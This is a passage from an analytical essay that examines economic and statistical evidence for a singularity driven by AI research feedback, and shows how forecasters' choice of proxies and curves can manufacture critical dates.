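With $r = 2$, a singularity requires $\beta$ above 0.5. A record of exponential growth can't rule one out, because $\beta$ might rise once machines start doing the research.

Estimating $\beta$ requires evidence that more ideas *cause* more research effort. A plot of past research effort against past ideas isn't enough. During steady growth $g_R = g_A/r$, so the plot always gives $\beta = 1/r$, exactly on the borderline, even if governments increased research budgets for reasons unrelated to ideas.

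The equation also assumes that new ideas affect research immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time one pass through the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. If every improvement takes at least a month to affect research, each month's growth depends only on ideas from earlier months. The total stays finite at every date, although it can grow faster than exponentially.

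### Falling research productivity

Research productivity is the percentage growth in ideas per unit of research effort, or $g_A/R$. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that it had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports their finding that semiconductor research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since chips kept improving at the same rate, research effort must have risen eighteen-fold. The return to research follows in three steps:

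1. A doubling every two years gives $g_A = \ln 2/2$, or about 35 per cent a year.
2. An eighteen-fold rise over 43 years gives $g_R = \ln 18/43$, or about 6.7 per cent a year.
3. The return to research is therefore $r = 35/6.7$, or about 5.2. If $\lambda = 1$, then $\varphi$ is about 0.81.

An eighteen-fold fall is weaker evidence against a singularity than it sounds, because $\varphi$ is not far below 1. If a 10 per cent improvement in chips had caused slightly more than a 2 per cent rise in research effort, the equation would have diverged.

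The estimate for farming is very different. Thorstad cites figures for rich countries from 1971 to 1991, when research spending rose by over 60 per cent and the growth rate of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. If yields grew by roughly 2 per cent a year, these figures imply a $\varphi$ of about −0.6 with $\lambda = 1$, so a singularity would require $\beta$ above 1.6. Research productivity fell in both industries, and the estimates differ only because it fell by different amounts relative to the progress made.

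Falling productivity need not slow progress in calendar time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate if the gain from more people working in parallel and sharing their results outweighs the extra effort that each advance needs. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson accepts that exponential growth in the number of researchers has produced only constant growth in income per head over the past 80 years. He still considers explosive growth from advanced AI plausible, because AI could enlarge the research workforce much faster than population growth can.

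Fort and colleagues (2025), in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether ideas have become harder to find. They linked American firms to their patents and found that patents per researcher had risen, while the part of firms' growth unrelated to patenting had fallen. So research has become harder if $A$ stands for productivity, but not if it stands for patents, though patent counts can rise without any increase in invention.

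### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for feedback through the whole economy. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argues that everything depends on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. A standard formula for output $Y$ shows why it matters:

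$$Y = \left[a(BK)^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $K$ is information capital, such as computers and software, $B$ is its efficiency, $L$ is labour and $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, then $\rho$ is negative, and labour limits output even with infinite computing. If $\sigma$ is above 1, output eventually becomes proportional to $BK$. If the economy then invests a fixed share of output in information capital, $K$ grows at a rate proportional to $B$, so growth accelerates as computers improve.

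In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, $B$ grows at 10 per cent a year and $\sigma = 1.25$. Economic growth goes off the chart after about 70 years, but it remains finite at every date because $B$ grows on a fixed schedule, which makes output a double exponential. Nordhaus defines the singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, notes that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation is constant.

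The model leads to six tests, which Nordhaus applied to American data:

| Test | Why it follows if $\sigma$ exceeds 1 | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is $\sigma$ above 1? | This is the condition itself | Ambiguous: close to 1 | None |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Output accelerates while labour does not | Failed: it peaked in the 1950s | None |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Capital replaces labour | Passed: up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100 |
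| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | Information capital gets better and more plentiful | Failed: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | None |
| Is information's share of all capital rising? | Investment shifts to what improves fastest | Passed | Over a century away |
| Do other industries show hidden gains? | Unmeasured improvements in computing should raise their productivity | Failed through 2014 | None |

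The date of 2100 is where capital's share would reach 80 per cent, the level at which growth passes 20 per cent a year in the simulation. Nordhaus gives a margin of 20 years either way. (The summary table in the paper says 100 years from the time of writing, but the stated trend fits 2100 better.)

The ambiguous result for $\sigma$ makes these dates less reliable. In the formula above, the ratio of capital's share to labour's is proportional to $(BK/L)^{\rho}$. Raising capital's share from 40 to 80 per cent multiplies that ratio by six. To produce that change, effective capital per worker must rise 36-fold if $\sigma = 2$, about 7,800-fold if $\sigma = 1.25$ and about $2 \times 10^{16}$-fold if $\sigma = 1.05$. The data can't reliably distinguish values of $\sigma$ near 1 from 1 itself.

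Nordhaus also checked whether consumers shift their spending towards goods whose prices fall quickly. Across 89 categories since 1929, the share of spending on such goods tended to fall slightly. This slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, and a shift in the other direction could not have produced a singularity on its own.

Nordhaus (2015) concluded from a first version of the tests that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published version (Nordhaus 2021), reports the same conclusion. The tests it lists include wage growth, which was slowing, and the price of capital, which was falling only slowly outside computing. One participant objects that the tests use a fairly short record and strong assumptions about how new technology would enter the economy. The 2017 results also predate the boom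 in AI investment, which would probably show up first in information's share of capital.

### The argument over AI research

National productivity figures could miss a feedback loop within a few AI companies. Thorstad nevertheless doubts that such a loop would last, and gives five reasons:

- Sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
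- One slow step can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's work becomes instantaneous, the program still runs only ten times as fast.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit hardware.
- Exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings.

The second reason lowers $\varphi$, and the third limits $\beta$. Neither rules out a singularity unless its effect is quantified, as the semiconductor case shows. The last reason depends partly on the scale of measurement. In chess, a 400-point rating lead means odds of ten to one, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially growing odds against an opponent whose rating stays fixed. Thorstad's stronger point is that a period of fast growth proves little about growth over many further orders of magnitude, and the population record supports this.

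*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply that Davidson co-wrote, distinguishes a strong hypothesis of sustained explosive growth from a weak one of a rapid but limited burst. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. For the strong version, it uses estimates of $r$ from fields of software. A draft put the figure for linear programming, a method of finding the best use of limited resources, at 1.51, but a reader pointed out that a fuller model in the same source gave 1.08. Another figure at issue had a 90 per cent range of 0.82 to 2.42, so it didn't establish that $r$ was above 1.

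Even an $r$ above 1 implies a singularity only if research effort rises at least nearly in proportion to the quality of AI. The draft assumed that the number of effective AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computation. The same reader objected that copies of one system share its blind spots, so a thousand copies are worth less than a thousand different people. The reply was that a company soon runs out of top candidates to hire but could copy its best researcher indefinitely. Both points seem right, and we would need experiments to tell which matters more.

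*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The two loops together can therefore overcome diminishing returns, given the simulation's parameters.

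### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop as it operates now. They take $A$ to be algorithmic efficiency. Their test is whether growth would keep accelerating without any outside increase in computing or staff, and it amounts to $r\beta > 1$, with $\beta$ split into two links:

1. Better algorithms make models more capable. From data on training computation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a rise of about 15 per cent in efficiency adds one point to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
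2. More capable models add to research effort. If $r = 1$, the loop sustains itself when that extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second link, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models improved by 16 points over the same period, so productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops appear to be strengthening.

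The threshold depends heavily on how fast $A$ has grown. The next table uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite and keeps their assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Growth of efficiency per year | What it covers | $r$ | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
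| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

The gain of 9 per cent a point in the last row would pass the test, but it is almost certainly too high. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and people are only one input to research. If one estimate is right that salaries are about a third of research costs, the gain in total effort falls to about 3 per cent a point.

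A second method uses spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite work implying that one point on the index is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. For one point to raise total research effort by 15 per cent, running AI models would have to account for between half and all of research spending. AI companies don't publish that share. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At a wage of $150 an hour, a researcher's day costs $1,200, so AI would be a third of the combined cost, and a smaller share once experiments are included. The median would not reflect a few very heavy users, but the loop is below the threshold by this method too.

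The gain per point could keep rising as models improve, or fall as they run out of easy tasks. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this with a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder, METR roughly estimated that people needed 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent of speedup. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents made little further progress after a few thousand dollars.

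Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026) about an earlier version, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure: the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress on the same work.

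These findings are compatible. If people do as much research as before and the 26 per cent that Claude leads is additional, total work is $1/(1-0.26)$, or 1.35 times what it was. The result is the same if Claude takes over 26 per cent of a fixed workload and does it instantly. To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to lead half the work. Even a 35 per cent increase assumes that the work Claude leads is as valuable as the rest, and that experiments don't delay it.

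Claude's share, $s$, can't exceed 100%, so it can't itself show a singularity. Extrapolating $1/(1-s)$ would give a false singularity date, just as extrapolating $1/(1-\rho)$ does with correlations. If $s$ kept rising by 25 points every six months, that date would be early 2028.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but AI increases lines of code much more than it increases finished software. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Choosing better experiments matters for $\beta$, but a win rate doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

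### The feedback still needs a measure of $A$

Some errors in the measure of $A$ cancel out. If someone records $A^2$ instead of $A$, $r$ doubles and $\beta$ halves, so $r\beta$ stays the same. The errors cancel only if $r$ and $\beta$ are estimated from the same measure of $A$. Multiplying an $r$ based on patents by a $\beta$ based on benchmark scores would give a meaningless product.

A logarithmic measure causes more trouble. Suppose the total feedback exponent is 1.05, so $A$ is heading for a singularity, but the tester records $B = \ln A$. The rate of change of $B$ is proportional to $e^{0.05B}$, so a 1 per cent rise in $B$ raises that rate by $0.05B$ per cent. The measured feedback exponent therefore stays below 1 until $B$ reaches 20, and until then the tester would wrongly conclude that the feedback was too weak to produce a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by using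 the exponential of the Capabilities Index.

Researchers also rarely observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually calculate it as whatever improvement in capability $C$ the growth in training computation $T$ doesn't explain, so that $A = C/T$. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can fail with an extreme example in which algorithms help only as far as there is enough computation to use them:

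$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If the true $A$ stays at 1,000 while $T$ rises from 10 to 40, capability rises from 100 to 1,600 and the calculated efficiency $C/T$ rises from 10 to 40. The tester records a fourfold improvement in algorithms although nobody has discovered anything. If computing then stopped growing, the apparent progress would stop too, and an $r$ estimated from the earlier years would greatly overstate the feedback.

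The evidence suggests that algorithms have improved more for large training runs than for small ones. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that help large runs because computing kept growing, and they might find different ones if it stopped growing. Measuring efficiency separately at several fixed amounts of computation would at least show how much of the recorded progress depends on scale.

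## Choosing a measure because it fits

A straight line through two or three values of $1/g$ gives a critical date of March 2023 for AI chip sales, February 2026 for GitHub commits, late 2029 for the largest AI machine, 2030 for world trade in goods and 2047 for energy use. Other series give no date. None of these dates is evidence for a singularity, but a tester who published only one of them would seem to have found such evidence.

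### How many tries it takes

Suppose that a series with no singularity has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test for one by accident. If a tester tries $n$ independent series, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

That chance is 41 per cent for five series and 88 per cent for twenty. Nobody has to cheat, because the chance is still 88 per cent if twenty people test one series each and only those who find a date write about it. Sandberg warns of a related bias in the choice of curve, since people who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try fitting a model that contains one.

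Each series also comes in many versions. The energy series, for example, gives a date if it runs from 1900 to 2000 but not if it runs from 1950 to 2024. Adding a constant can produce a date for a series that otherwise has none. In the earlier example of steady 4 per cent growth with 100 added to every reading, a line through the first and last values of $1/g$ reaches zero around year 72. Three possible start years, a stock or a flow, a total or a figure per person, and an added constant or none make 24 versions of one series, so five series give 120 versions to try.

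Those 120 tries are equivalent to far fewer independent tries, because versions of the same series share most of their errors. Different series can also be correlated. If the test scores of twenty series are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one series passes by accident falls from 88 to about 52 per cent, the same as for seven independent series.

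Correlation doesn't change the average number of accidental passes, which is still two in twenty. It makes them cluster, so often no series passes and sometimes several pass at once. A tester can easily mistake such a cluster for confirmation, as with the three GitHub counts that all pointed to early 2026.

### A Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026 Pedersen published *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking essay that calculates the date of the singularity to the millisecond. It uses five measures of AI:

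- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- tokens, or pieces of text, per dollar
- the interval between releases of leading models
- the number of arXiv papers on "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in models unexpectedly, over the previous twelve months
- the share of code written by Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

Pedersen fitted a hyperbola with an added constant to each series:

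$$y = \frac{k}{t_c - t} + c$$

As $t_c$ moves far into the future, this curve approaches a straight line. When Pedersen fitted all five series with a shared date, the search for that date reached the edge of its range.

To avoid this, Pedersen looked for a peak in $R^2$. For each series, a program steps through the trial dates and records how well the best hyperbola fits at each. If $R^2$ rises to a maximum at some date and then declines, that date is the series' estimate. If $R^2$ keeps rising as the hyperbola straightens, the series gives no estimate. Only the series of papers on emergence had a peak, at 2034. Pedersen reports that straight lines fitted the other four series better, but the Copilot series has only two points, which any curve with two constants fits perfectly.

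The rule does prevent the edge of the search range from posing as a result. But it compares the hyperbola only with a straight line, never with an exponential, so it gives a date to almost anything that bends upwards. Take a series that doubles every five years, from 100 to 200 to 400. The hyperbola

$$y = \frac{6000}{20 - t} - 200$$

passes through all three values and diverges in year 20.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola |
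|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 141 | 143 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 |
| 7.5 | 283 | 280 |
| 10 | 400 | 400 |
| 15 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,600 | infinite |

Over the ten years of data, the curves are never more than about 1 per cent apart. A perfect exponential would therefore pass the test with an excellent fit and a clear peak.

Even a straight-line series can pass the test, because random errors bend it slightly upwards about half the time, and any upward bend produces a peak at some finite date. If the four series with enough data to be counted were all straight lines with independent errors, at least one would have a peak 94 per cent of the time, though some of those peaks would be outside the range of dates searched.

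Pedersen's choice of scale also affected which series could be given a date. The values for tokens per dollar spanned five orders of magnitude, so Pedersen took their logarithm before fitting. A straight line on the log scale is an exponential curve on the original scale, and the rule could have given that curve a date. Pedersen left the number of papers on its original scale. The essay concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people are getting excited at an accelerating one, but this contrast depends partly on taking the logarithm of only one series.

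#### The correction that changed nothing

The essay's sensitivity test drops one series at a time and repeats the fit. The date changes only when the papers on emergence are dropped, and it then jumps to the end of the search range.

A reader, Connor Shepherd, then noticed that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, by 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points. Pedersen corrected them on 11 February, ran the fit again and got the same date to the millisecond. MMLU had no peak before or after the correction, so its scores could not affect the result. Only one of the five measures determined the date, although it seemed to come from all five. The essay's 95 per cent interval allows for scatter around the curve, but not for the choice of that series from the five.

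Pedersen admits all this and describes the result as a singularity in human attention. Even that overstates the result, because when researchers take up a new term, the number of papers using it starts near zero and rises steeply, whether or not the underlying subject is progressing. Dividing by the number of all AI papers would correct for the growth of the field, but the measure could then never exceed 100 per cent.

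### When two curves face different tests

Researchers can also search over fitting methods, which is how the originator of the phase-transition conjecture found a singularity in METR's time horizons. The LessWrong contributor gjm checked the code and found that it had fitted the power law to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. It had then compared the errors on the original scale, where a few large recent values dominate. Fitting to logarithms gives those values no special weight, so the exponential was bound to look worse.

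| Curve | Fitted to | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | logarithms | 1.29 |
| Power law, $\gamma = 2$ | original values | 0.21 |
| Exponential | original values | 0.11 |
| Power law, $\gamma = 2$ | logarithms | 6.9 |

The original comparison was between the first two rows. When the curves are fitted in the same way, the exponential fits better on either scale. gjm also found that a double exponential and an S-shaped curve fitted about as well by eye, although the double exponential implies much faster future growth and the S-shaped curve much slower.

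The critical date was just as flexible, because *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* tried five values of the exponent:

| Exponent $\gamma$ | Critical date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

Each step up in the exponent makes the predicted date about six months later. The fit kept improving above 3, but the originator preferred exponents of 3 or less, partly because critical exponents in physics are usually close to 1. The date fell in 2025 or 2026 more because of this preference than because of the data. The earliest date was certainly wrong, since METR was still measuring a finite horizon in February 2026. The next two dates have also passed, but METR's tasks are too short to test them.

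### How several series came to agree on 2052

Johansen and Sornette had a better argument for their date of 2052, because data on population, world output and stock markets all seemed to give that date. But the plain power law gave later dates. They then added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches. Such oscillations have a basis in the physics of some other systems.

| Series | Plain power law | With oscillations |
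|---|---|---|
| World population | 2078 | 2056 (second-best fit 2079) |
| Dow Jones share index | 2068 | 2053 |
| S&P share index | 2067 | no date reported |

The final formula for the Dow has nine free constants. Many combinations fitted almost equally well, so only those whose constants fell within certain ranges were kept. These ranges were based mainly on earlier work on stock-market crashes. Most fits failed this condition, leaving five. The restriction is understandable, since the errors alone couldn't identify the best fit, but it makes the agreement between 2053 and 2056 less impressive than agreement between two unrestricted fits.

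They also fitted the power law to population itself but to the *logarithm* of output and share prices, so the series have the same singularity date but follow different curves.

Johansen and Sornette checked the population date by repeating the fit on eight versions of the data. Seven gave similar results, but the eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a different one. That result deserved more weight than each of the others because it was the closest to a forecast made before growth began to slow.

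Their fit forecast that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so the first forecast was a few years early. It ended 2025 at about 48,000, so it would have to more than double in 2026 to meet the second. They had warned readers to treat the extrapolation with caution close to the critical date, but 2026 is 27 years before the critical date they gave for the Dow.

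### Dates from lists of events

Other forecasts don't measure a quantity at all. They use a list of important events, and if each interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, the events crowd together towards a limit. Sandberg describes an extreme case, the "mindsteps" of Gerald Hawkins, which are fundamental changes in human thinking. Hawkins dated the $n$th mindstep by

$$M_n = -30{,}629 + 98{,}048\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{4^n}\right)$$

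The series converges on 2053. Hawkins based it on five data points, but the formula needs three constants: a starting date, a scale and the ratio of 1/4.

It also places a mindstep in 2021, followed by others in 2045 and 2051. A believer could count the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, or ChatGPT, released eleven months later, as the 2021 mindstep, and a sceptic could reject both. Without a rule for what counts as a mindstep, neither an event nor the lack of one can test the forecast. Sandberg also cites Laurent Nottale and colleagues, who arrived at about 2080 from a list of economic crises.

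#### Memory makes hyperbolas

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Schmidhuber compiled a list of this kind and then explained why readers should distrust it. Counting back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes, he found major developments 512 lifetimes earlier, then 256, 128 and so on, down to personal computers and the Web half a lifetime before 2040. He allowed each event an error of about 10 per cent. Together, these windows cover 30 per cent of all history, which makes it easy to find something important in each.

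Schmidhuber disclosed that he was born in 1963, wanted to witness the singularity and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. He then imagined historians in 1525 doing the same exercise. Western printing appeared around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed after another 24. If the intervals kept halving, they would converge in 1540.

His explanation is that people and history books give equal space to ever longer periods as they go further back. The years between two and four lifetimes ago, for example, get about as much space as those between four and eight.

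Listing events more densely toward the present can produce an exact hyperbola. Suppose a history book lists one event for each doubling of distance from the present, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 years ago. The interval after an event $x$ years ago is $x/2$, so the rate of events is $2/x$. The exponent is 1, and the critical date is the year the book was written. Sandberg also warns that there is more information about recent times, and that recent events may seem more dramatic simply because they are close.

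#### One list, two conclusions

In 2002 the forecaster Theodore Modis published a list of evolutionary turning points from several sources. He assumed that the jump in complexity at each one was inversely proportional to the time until the next. An S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up, so he expected change to slow down. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of fundamental change was doubling every decade. Modis replied by criticizing Kurzweil's method and questioning whether the data were independent. The list could not settle the argument because its last few intervals fit both an S-shaped curve and an exponential one.

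#### The strongest case for the pattern

*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) gives the best defence of such lists. It compares Modis's 27 milestones with a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Modis and Panov worked independently and cited no sources in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists. The two lists of events hardly match for long stretches of prehistory.

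Korotayev took one divided by the interval to the next event as the rate of change, and fitted a power law to each list.

| Data | Critical date | Exponent | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's milestones | 2029 | 1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov's revolutions | 2027 | 1.01 | 0.9991 |

An exponential curve fitted far worse. The exponents and dates are also close to those of the 1960 population curve, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about how both lists selected and dated their events, and took the lists seriously only after seeing how similar the results were.

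This is good evidence that both lists follow nearly the same pattern, but weak evidence for the date. Moving the critical date by a century changes the predicted rate for an event a billion years ago by one part in ten million. Almost all the information about the date comes from the last few events, where the lists are least independent. Both lists have an event in 1950 and their next one in the 1990s.

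Modis's rates scatter around the fitted curve by about 20 per cent, which gives his critical date a standard error of roughly fifteen years. Agreement to within two years is therefore partly luck. Including or omitting a single event can also matter a great deal. On the fitted curve, the 45-year interval after 1950 corresponds to a critical date of 2042. Counting the Moon landing of 1969 would have split that interval into two, which correspond to 1989 and 2022.

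The memory explanation predicts an exponent of 1, as in both lists, and a critical date close to the time of writing. Panov's calculation, presented in 2003, gave a critical date of 2004. Korotayev's later dates for the two lists are less than two standard errors from 2003, if the standard error for Panov's list is similar to the other list's. Memory need not be the whole explanation, since population also accelerated and nobody chose population figures for being memorable. But we can't use the event lists to distinguish an acceleration in history from an acceleration in what people remember.

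The match with population is also less direct than it looks. Bellina and colleagues object that the population hyperbola describes a total, while the milestone hyperbola describes a rate, and the total number of milestones grows only logarithmically. Korotayev acknowledges this difference and cites a possible link found by Alexey Fomin, who noticed that during human history population grew by a similar factor, around 2.8, between one revolution and the next. If so, hyperbolic population growth would produce a hyperbolic rate of revolutions. But then the two curves aren't independent evidence, and revolutions should have stopped accelerating when population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1970s.

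Korotayev thinks they did. He sees no reason to expect an explosion in 2027 or 2029, and interprets the fitted date as a sign that long acceleration is giving way to slower change. Sergey Grinchenko analysed a similar list in 2001, found a critical date of 1981, and also expected deceleration afterwards. In its strongest form, the argument is that a hyperbola describes the past well. Korotayev, its leading defender, doesn't use the curve to predict a singularity.

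### A sceptic can search too

Someone who doubts the hypothesis has just as many measures to choose from. The citation-based index of knowledge, the logarithm of any exponential and any score with a ceiling can all be used to argue against it. Sandberg also describes work by David LePoire, who divided the history of physics into subfields and fitted an S-shaped curve to their progress. The curve's midpoint was 1925, which would mean that physics passed its singularity a century ago.

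The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Suppose the hypothesis is true, but each of five independent proxies has a 30 per cent chance of missing the acceleration. A sceptic who tries all five has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one that shows nothing unusual. A straight line is evidence against a singularity only if the measure would have visibly curved if one were approaching.

### Safeguards

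A tester can't avoid making choices, but can make them before seeing the results and show what the alternatives would have given.

1. **Name the measures in advance.** Publish one main proxy each for knowledge, technology and interdependence, with the evidence for how each relates to the hidden quantity. List the events that would disqualify a proxy, such as a new tool that makes papers cheaper to write.
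2. **Fix the contest.** Choose the start year, the scale and the rival curves before fitting. Include an exponential and a chain of exponentials, and fit every curve to the same data with the same measure of error. Leave the exponent free.
3. **Publish every series tried, including those with no date.** To keep the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10 per cent, divide 10 per cent by the number of tries. With twenty series, each has to pass a test that an ordinary series would pass only 0.5 per cent of the time. This is stricter than necessary when the series are correlated.
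4. **Run all the defensible versions.** If there are 24 reasonable combinations of start year, scale and other choices, report all 24 critical dates. If eight of them have no date and the others run from 2031 to 2090, the result is that whole range.
5. **Put invented data through the same search.** Simulate series that grow exponentially, with realistic errors, changes in coverage and correlations between them. Then apply the whole procedure, including the choice of the best series, and count how often it finds a singularity. This measures the false-alarm rate directly. Pedersen's rule would have failed this check at once.
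6. **Require the three quantities to agree on $t_c$.** Fit them separately and check whether their intervals overlap. If three accidental dates fall at random between 2027 and 2100, they land within ten years of one another only about 5 per cent of the time. With five candidates for each quantity, however, there are 125 possible trios, and on average about six would agree by accident. Agreement is therefore informative only for proxies chosen in advance, and it doesn't rule out a shared cause such as the spread of AI tools.
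7. **Keep a holdout and use it once.** Years that nobody has seen yet are best. A hyperbola with a critical date of 2050 predicts growth of 4.2 per cent in 2026, 5 per cent in 2030 and 6.7 per cent in 2035, while the matching exponential stays at 4.2. Publish these rates with the fit, along with the size of error that would count as failure. If the first series fails and the tester tries another on the same years, the holdout has become part of the search.
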